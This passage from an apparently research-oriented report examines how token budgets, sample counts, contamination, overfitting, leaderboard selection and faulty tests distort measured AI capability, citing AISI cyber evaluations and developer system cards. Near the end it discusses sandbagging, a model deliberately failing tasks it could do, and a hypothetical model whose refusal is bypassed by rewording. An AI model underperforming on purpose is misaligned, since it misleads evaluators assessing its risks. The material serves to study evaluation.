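The first-token data also show which errors more draws could fix. In 43% of Llama-3.1 8B's errors, top-p sampling at 0.95 would keep the first token of the correct answer, so drawing more answers might have found it. In the other 57%, the sampler would never start with the expected token. About a quarter of those errors could still be fixed from another permitted first token, for example because the answer had more than one acceptable wording. Even a very large sample of direct answers would be unlikely to fix the rest.

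Changing the text before the answer can help much more than asking the same question repeatedly. The Gemma 3 models solved far fewer questions with 16 direct answers per question than with the one-token hint. With 16 answers that included reasoning, every model except the smallest solved a few percentage points more than with the hint, although each answer with reasoning takes more computation than a direct one.

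A tester who has the correct answer and access to the model's probabilities can find out which case applies. If the answer has a probability of 0.1% under the prompt, more draws are worth trying. If the probability is one in a billion, it makes more sense to try another wording, more context or reasoning. Without the answer, a tester who has drawn a thousand responses can't tell the two cases apart. Estimates based on lists of theorems have the same limitation, because they leave out theorems that only a different prompt would make likely.

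A prompt can suppress an answer by letting the model reply "unsure", an option testers often include so that the model makes fewer things up. When Tao et al. blocked the tokens for that reply, Llama-3-70B's accuracy on questions about well-known entities rose from 11.2% to 23.0%. They also report that the right answer is among Llama-3-8B's five most probable tokens for 57.9% of questions, compared with 17.2% for the top token alone. This result is weaker evidence, because they count any token that shares three consecutive characters with the answer as correct.

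Finding a useful hint is much harder without knowing the answer. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B begin its answer to each question with each of 36 letters and digits in turn. The candidates included a correct answer for 64% of the questions, but choosing the most probable candidate gave a correct answer for only 52%, compared with 50% for greedy decoding. When the model's own first character was wrong, the continuation from the correct character had higher confidence than the typical alternative 83% of the time, but higher confidence than the continuation from the model's own character only 40% of the time.

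## How budgets change the measured ability of agents

An agent is a language model running in a loop. It issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next step, often hundreds of times. Evaluators stop each run at some limit on tokens, steps, time or money. They can therefore miss a capability if they stop every run before the agent has finished. They can also miss it if they do too few runs for a rare success to appear.

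Stopping too early is called truncation, and repeating the run does not fix it. Suppose that no run solves a certain task in under 12 million tokens, 40% of runs solve it within 20 million, and only 50% ever solve it. A tester has 100 million tokens to spend. Ten runs of 10 million tokens will all fail. Five runs of 20 million have a 92% chance of including a success, and one run of 100 million has a 50% chance. In general, if F(b) is the chance that a run succeeds within b tokens, splitting B tokens into k equal runs produces at least one success with probability

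1 − (1 − F(B/k))^k.

If an agent fails ten runs of 10 million tokens each, the tester can be 95% confident that its success rate is below 26%, but only for runs of that length. Similarly, if top-p sampling excludes an answer, drawing more samples will not produce it.

### Cyber tasks that take tens of millions of tokens

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this effect with the security company Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes runs of up to 50 million tokens on tasks in which agents must find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled, and newer models gained more than older ones. The agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

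In the 71-task version of the suite that AISI used in a later paper, 8% would be about six tasks. Some of those late solutions may also be partly due to chance. With only five runs per task, as in that paper, an agent that can sometimes solve a task within 8 million tokens might happen to solve it only in a run that uses more.

The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, is a clearer case of truncation. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

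Tasks that take people longer generally need more tokens. AISI compared the human time for each of 289 cyber and software tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. The token count grew roughly as a power of the human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend.

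A larger token budget per run can raise the cost of each success. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. In the invented example, runs limited to 10 million tokens never succeed. With a limit of 20 million, each success takes at most 50 million tokens on average. With a limit of 100 million, each success takes more than 110 million on average, because half the runs use the whole budget and still fail.

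### How the budget changes the time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. AISI, which uses a reliability of 80%, estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the horizon of the best models on its cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. The larger budget also makes progress look faster. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. An increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months, for example, to about three months.

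The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few of those were timed with real experts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In that post, AISI says it keeps the 2.5-million limit to compare models over time, and that without the limit models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. Its later estimate uses a penalised fit, which can return a finite horizon even when a model solves almost every task, though the result then depends partly on the penalty.

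One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours with the same increase in budget. This is firmer evidence because both figures lie within the range of task lengths tested.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, so any successes the token limit prevented were on shorter tasks. AISI's argument that a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first therefore does not hold for every model.

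### Longer runs, repeated submissions and fresh starts

An agent with a larger budget can work longer on one solution, submit more answers or start again. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tried to separate these. They tested three Claude Opus models and three GPT-5 models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks:

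- TerminalBench, a set of tasks carried out through a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software engineering problems
- 12 public FrontierMath problems
- Humanity's Last Exam, without its multiple-choice questions
- the hard part of HealthBench, which grades answers in medical conversations against criteria written by doctors

Each model made ten runs per task and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In five runs, the software reported whether each answer was correct or, on HealthBench, gave its score. In the other five, the software confirmed only that each answer had been saved. When a run grew too long for the model to process at once, a summary replaced the earlier part. A run ended early if a second model classified at least three consecutive answers as equivalent.

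The table gives the average gains in percentage points. The second column lists the usual published token limit and the highest limit tested, and the third gives the gain from raising the limit from the usual one to the highest. The next two columns compare the first submission with the best one, and the last compares ten short runs with one long run that uses the same total number of tokens.

| Benchmark | Token limit | Larger limit | Resubmitting, no feedback | Resubmitting, feedback | Ten short runs |
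|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1M to 10M | 11.7 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5M | 11.9 | 9.3 | 25.2 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M to 30M | 0.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10M | 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.7 | 28.3 |

Each new submission also uses tokens, so the gains overlap and can't be added together. The FrontierMath gain from a larger limit is only one or two problems out of 12, and the newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training.

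The small gain on TerminalBench depends on the starting point of 7.3 million tokens, which corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours. The median time limit is 15 minutes. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the token limit rises from 1 million to 10 million. A tester who uses the shorter limits could therefore miss much more capability than the table suggests.

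Splitting a token budget across ten short runs works better than spending it on one long run only if each short run is long enough to make progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs did better once the total budget reached about 219,000 tokens, while on SWE-Bench Pro the total had to reach 23 to 30 million. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten runs of 1 million tokens than with one run of 10 million. One million is the usual limit for that benchmark, so repeating the standard test ten times would have revealed less of these models' ability than running it once with ten times the limit. The comparison used 12 problems, however, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

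Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs solved it, which rules out most lucky successes. By this measure, newer models could solve more tasks on all five benchmarks and on AISI's cyber suite. A low budget can therefore hide part of the improvement from one model to the next.

### When more tokens do not help

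HealthBench scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens for all six models, and a budget hundreds of times larger added almost nothing. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

At the highest token limits, when models received feedback, 39% of failed runs on TerminalBench had used up their tokens, compared with 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Nearly all the other SWE-Bench Pro failures were runs that stopped because the model kept submitting equivalent answers. A larger token limit would not have changed those runs, although a different prompt or set of tools might have.

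Agents can also use a large budget to refine a poor plan. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examines agents that try to improve other models by training them further. On grade-school maths, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agents used extra tokens to refine their initial strategy and rarely found a better one. In such cases, starting again may help more than continuing the same run.

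### Feedback that a user may not have

McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model received no feedback. But a user would have to know which submission to trust. When they scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, having another language model choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

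Telling a model whether its answers are correct can inflate its score further. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers raised the score by 9.3 points without this feedback and by 25.2 points with it. A researcher with an open question has no answer key to check each attempt against, so the larger gain is weak evidence of how useful the model would be to that person. The feedback is more realistic for computer attacks, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. A programmer can also run tests, though these may miss errors that a benchmark's hidden checks would catch.

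### What developers report

Readers often can't tell which limits a test used. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources that report results on the five benchmarks, including model announcements, leaderboards and system cards (documents in which developers describe a model's safety tests). Of these, 42 listed no token limit, 47 listed no time limit, and 34 listed no number of runs per task. Some of these tests may have had no such limit or used the benchmark's default.

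OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives the number of attempts, but no token limit, for its tests of attacks on simulated networks. A model passes a scenario if at least one of 16 trials succeeds. GPT-5.4 failed four of the 15 scenarios, but 16 failures in a scenario are compatible with a success rate of up to 17%. An older model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had passed one of those four, so that scenario was possible in that setup.

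OpenAI also concluded that it could rule out "High" capability in AI self-improvement, the level of a good mid-career research engineer, for GPT-5.4. One of the three tests behind this conclusion asked the model to diagnose 20 real research problems and graded one attempt at each. Grading one attempt is reasonable, since an engineer who is right once in a hundred tries is not very useful. But cutting a run short could still make a capable model look incapable, and OpenAI acknowledges in the same card that its results are a lower bound and that longer runs might exceed them.

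OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) repeats that warning and includes a good example of why it matters. Without expert guidance, Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working attack on a widely used browser, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. That attack worked on a version without some of the normal protections, and Astra took 12 more hours to adapt it to the official release.

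Other tests in the card have much shorter limits. One test of self-improvement gives Astra five hours to train a small model, half the time allowed in the original benchmark. In reverse engineering, Astra's score rose from 88.0% to 99.2% with four attempts instead of one, and that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 55.9% to 68.7%, as OpenAI also notes in its launch announcement.

The card is less specific about biology. OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need to be treated as having "Critical" biological capability because it scored below the threshold on all four relevant tests. In one, the model must predict which variants of a virus's protein shell will assemble properly. The card describes the data and tools but gives neither the number of attempts nor a token limit.

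Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a similar test, developed with the same company, Dyno Therapeutics. The card specifies eight attempts per condition, 2 million tokens, 24 hours and one graphics processor, so readers can see what the result covers. Mythos 5.1 exceeded the benchmark for notable capability on this test, but Anthropic still judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons.

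That judgment rests largely on experts who worked with the model and found its ideas unoriginal and its strategic judgment poor, even with persistent effort. Anthropic likewise relies on broader evidence, including its staff's everyday use of the model before release, to judge that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace its researchers. Token limits affect this kind of evidence less than they affect short tests, but it is hard to use it to bound how often the model would succeed.

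### What a claim of "cannot" would need

One verified success is enough to show that an agent can do a task at least occasionally. A claim that it cannot do the task needs a stated success rate, enough failed runs to rule out any higher rate, and a budget large enough for the agent to finish. At 95% confidence, eight failures in a row rule out only success rates above 31%, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299.

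In March 2026, AISI's 50-million-token runs cost about $10 each on average. At that price, 299 runs would cost about $3,000 for one task and more than $200,000 for a suite of 71 tasks. The real cost would probably be higher, because failed runs tend to use more of the token budget. A developer could afford this for a few tasks that matter to a safety decision, but testing every task this way would be expensive.

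Evaluators can check whether the token limit was high enough by plotting success against the number of tokens and reporting how many failures hit the limit. More runs at the same limit would not show this. AISI recommends publishing such curves and is trying to identify the smallest budget beyond which a model solves no new tasks.

A flat curve can mislead if it shows only complete successes. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, within 30 million tokens. The testers could still see progress because they also counted the steps each model completed.

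## How undersampling differs from contamination and overfitting

Contamination and benchmark overfitting usually make a model look more capable than it is, while undersampling makes it look less capable. A contaminated model does better on the leaked test questions than on equivalent new ones. Benchmark overfitting can produce the same gap without any leak if developers tune a model towards one test, or try many versions and keep the highest-scoring one.

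Contamination and tuning change the model, whereas undersampling only limits what the evaluator sees. These errors can occur together. Suppose 20 of 100 problems leaked into a model's training data, so it always solves them, and it has a 10% chance of solving each of the other 80 per attempt. With one attempt per problem, it scores about 28%, nearly three times what it would score on new problems. But 28 is far too low as a count of the problems it can solve, because it would solve all 100 with enough attempts.

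### A fresh copy of an old test

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes a new version of GSM8k, a popular set of grade-school maths problems. Researchers at the data company Scale AI built the new set, GSM1k, from 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from language models. They matched the two sets on the number of steps and the size of the answers. In 15 minutes, human testers solved an average of 4.36 new problems or 4.07 old ones. When shown four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

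The worst models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Models in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no gap. With about 1,200 problems in each set and accuracy near 80%, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 8 points but could explain a gap of 2. Even the overfitted models had real ability. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

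Contamination probably explains only part of the gap. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8k test questions tended to lose more points, but the relationship was loose. Mixtral-8x22b assigned the questions the lowest probability of any model and its instruction-tuned version assigned them the highest, yet the two had similar gaps. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected training data resembling the benchmark, or chose between versions of a model by their benchmark scores. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds that the new problems could be harder in some way that the matching missed. The human results make this less likely, though they can't rule out a difference that affects only models.

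An easier method is to change the names and numbers in existing problems. GSM-Symbolic, a 2025 benchmark, did this with 100 GSM8k problems, and many models did worse on the altered versions. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the test on 15 models and found almost no drop for Gemma-7B, whose score went from 48.0% to 47.7%. The original study had reported a fall from 50.0% to 25.6% for the same model.

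All 15 models still scored lower on the altered problems, by a median of 3.4 points. But nine of the drops were less than twice the usual spread between different sets of altered problems, so each of those could be due to chance. The models were also all tested on the same 100 original problems, which may have had easier numbers. Phi-2 is the clearest exception, because it fell from 60.0% to 39.7% and had also dropped on GSM1k.

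*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on new competitions soon after each one takes place. It found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024, a competition that supplied some of the evidence in the dispute over reinforcement learning.

A question with a recent date may not be new. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 580 code repositories, nearly all created after the stated training cutoffs of three models. For each model, it found strong signs of memorisation in about 15% of the repositories. One of the flagged repositories was a collection of teaching projects similar to one that had been online since 2018. The check should flag about 5% of repositories by chance, so the true share may be closer to 10%.

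### Contaminating models on purpose

In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set in their training data. With greedy decoding, models that had seen up to ten copies scored about the same as uncontaminated models, but at around 100 copies scores jumped to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the questions or changed the numbers, the contaminated models scored almost zero, so they had memorised the solutions without learning the maths.

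Random sampling hid much of this memorisation. For models trained on 1,000 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of up to 40. The score fell most on long solutions, because one wrong token can lead to more errors in the rest. If the sampler picks the memorised token 99% of the time, 37% of samples reproduce a 100-token solution in full, but only 2% reproduce a 400-token solution.

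Schaeffer and colleagues call high temperature a "truth serum" because it removes the gains from contamination. This applies to the average score, but a memorised solution that still appears in 2% of samples is likely to appear at least once in a few hundred attempts. A high pass@k can therefore reflect memorised answers as well as skills the model rarely shows, and a tester would need new questions to tell them apart.

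These models have at most 344 million parameters and can do almost no competition maths. A larger model may learn something more general from leaked questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on half of MuSR's 250 story-based reasoning problems, with worked solutions from Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 66% to 88% on the half used in training, and to 87% on the other half. Training on rewritten versions of the questions raised accuracy about as much.

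New questions from the same source can therefore fail to reveal contamination, because the model has learned to solve that kind of question. Whether this counts as an error depends on how widely the learning applies. Accuracy on TrueDetective, a different set of detective stories, stayed at about 28%, which suggests that the gain was narrow. But guessing would score about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show any improvement. In programming, training on rewritten problems from one benchmark, MBPP, also raised the score on another, HumanEval, from 55% to 67%, which looks more like ordinary learning.

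Such near-copies are common. Spiesberger and colleagues searched a sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its later training data. They found equivalents of every MBPP test problem and of 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents. To imitate natural exposure, they trained three models on data with four equivalents of each MuSR question in every 10,000 examples. Accuracy on the MuSR questions without equivalents was 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training. For Olmo 3, part of that difference was due to the clean model getting worse.

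### Publishing the best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

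Each score depends on a limited number of votes, so it contains random error. If 27 versions are equally good and their errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the highest score will on average be 2.0 standard errors above the true level. The excess is about 0.6 standard errors with two versions and about 1.5 with ten.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±20 points. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and a developer who submitted 27 identical copies and kept the highest score could expect to gain about 21 points.

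Publishing only the highest of several scores also inflates results on small benchmarks, where random error is large. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 30 questions. With one answer per question, its score has a standard error of 9 points, so the best of 27 equally good versions will score about 68%. With four answers per question, the best score falls to about 59%. Balunovic and colleagues limit this inflation by running each model once per competition, with the settings its developer recommends and four answers per question.

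When the versions really differ in quality, choosing the best one also brings a real improvement. Let τ² be the variance of the versions' true scores and σ² the variance of the random error. If both follow bell curves, the real part of the winner's lead over the average version is on average

τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If the two variances are equal, half of the lead is real, and a new round of votes would probably remove the other half. Singh and colleagues also simulated this kind of selection, but they report its effect inconsistently. They give about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

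Collecting more Arena votes wouldn't remove the gains a model gets from tuning on Arena data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. The model had become better at the kind of question Arena users ask, so it would still score higher with more votes from the same users.

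### Contamination checks that draw too few answers

Evaluators can check for contamination by asking a model to reproduce a test question or its solution, but undersampling can make this check miss contamination. Greedy decoding never produces the passage that Hayes and colleagues found in 16.2% of samples, and five sampled answers would all miss it 41% of the time. The evaluator might then declare a contaminated benchmark clean and accept the inflated score. Computing the probability the model assigns to the text, where possible, avoids this problem.

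*SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic screened several SWE-bench test sets for signs of memorisation before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, and left the flagged problems out of its headline scores. Any memorised problem that the screen missed would still have counted toward those scores.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about each of the benchmark's 500 tasks. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task and changed its approach in response to the models' answers. Each model reproduced the original fix or specific wording from the description for some tasks. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) gave models progressively more of each task's description and found clear signs of leakage in more than 65% of tasks. A model that knows a popular project well could produce some of these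 signs by guessing, for example, which file contains the bug. The models also recalled specific code or test details for more than 18% of tasks, which is stronger evidence of leakage.

Other methods test for contamination by comparing a model's repeated answers, but they rely on opposite signs. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) treats identical solutions across separate sessions as a sign of memorisation, although a simple bug with one obvious fix would also produce them. *DVD* (2026) uses unusually large variation between samples as the sign, on the theory that a contaminated model switches between reciting memorised answers and composing new ones.

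Both signs can occur, depending on how often the model recites. If it recites with probability q, and recited answers differ from the others by an average of d on some measure, switching between the two adds q(1 − q)d² to the variance. This added variance is largest when the model recites half the time and zero when it always or never does. A text that appears once in a thousand answers adds almost no variance and rarely repeats, so neither method will detect it in a small sample.

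### Tests that reject correct answers

Programming benchmarks can have faulty tests, like the wrong answer keys in FrontierMath. OpenAI had engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the task description, so they reject a correct fix that uses any other name. With enough draws, a model that could fix the bug all along might happen to choose that name, and its success would look like a rare skill.

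A contaminated model has an advantage on tasks whose tests require a detail missing from the description, because it may have memorized that detail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and roughly which release had introduced it. Contamination can therefore partly cancel the effect of a faulty test.

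OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Human reviewers counted 249 broken tasks out of 731, or 34.1%. Some of these faults raise scores. For 9.4% of all tasks, reviewers most often complained that the tests were too weak and could accept an incomplete fix.

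The top score had already reached 80.3%, although the reviewers considered only 65.9% of the tasks sound. Even if the best model passed every sound task and every task with weak tests, it must also have passed about 5% of tasks whose main faults were strict tests or poor instructions. It may have inferred the missing requirements, guessed them or remembered them.

Scoring software can also lower results. Zhang and colleagues had to raise the default limit on answer length from 256 tokens to 1,000 because it cut some models off before they finished. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used evaluation program marked only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions as correct, and they worked with the program's developers to fix the error.

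### Telling the causes apart

A model may also refuse to answer, or deliberately give wrong answers to questions it could get right (sandbagging). The table shows the usual effects of four changes to a test that help separate these causes from the others.

| Cause | More samples | Fresh questions | Rephrasing | A cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few samples | Average steady, count of solved problems rises | Little change | Can make an answer much more or less likely | Often helps a lot |
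| Contamination | Average stays high, more memorised answers may appear | Score falls, unless the model has learned that kind of question | Score falls if the model memorised the wording | Can bring back the original text |
| Tuning to the test | Score stays high | Score falls on a different kind of test, but may hold on the same kind | Usually little change | Usually little change |
| Publishing the best score | Winner falls towards its true level | Winner falls towards its true level | New answers remove the lucky part | New answers remove the lucky part |
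| Refusal | Helps if the model sometimes answers | Little change | Often helps | May help |
| Deliberate underperformance | Score may stay low | Score stays low if the model still recognises a test | May help if the task no longer looks like a test | Model can ignore it |
| Faulty answer key | Helps only if an answer happens to match the key | Score rises if the new key is correct | Little change | Helps only if it points to the faulty key |
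| Lack of ability | Little change, apart from lucky guesses | Little change | Little change | Helps if it gives part of the answer away |

Deliberate underperformance is the hardest to detect, because the model may respond to changes in the test. One warning sign is a score below chance. A model that guesses on 16 questions with four options each will get all of them wrong only 1% of the time, so a score of zero suggests the model knows which answers to avoid. However, an honest and capable model could get the same score if the answer key were shifted by one place.

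Suppose a model fixes 20 out of 100 bugs with one attempt at each. When it gets 50 attempts per bug, its average success rate is still 20%, but it fixes 58 bugs at least once, including 38 that it missed with a single attempt. Its success rate on each of the other 42 could still be as high as about 6%.

After reading the failed attempts, the tester can explain the failures on 17 more bugs. Five of these look like security holes, and the model refuses to work on them until the tester rewords the request, after which it fixes all five. For the other 12, the model's fix works but fails the tests because they check for something the description doesn't mention. The tester then names the file that contains each remaining bug, and the model fixes nine more, though it no longer has to find the file itself. The last 16 remain unexplained. The model may lack the ability to fix them, need thousands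 of attempts or be failing on purpose.

Finally, the tester tries 100 new bugs of the same kind, and the model fixes 12 with one attempt at each. The drop from 20 to 12 has a standard error of about 5, so it could be due to chance. If a similar drop appears with several hundred bugs in each set, contamination or overfitting probably inflated the original score. The 20% would then overestimate how often the model fixes new bugs in one attempt, even though it could fix many more than 20 of the original 100 with more attempts.
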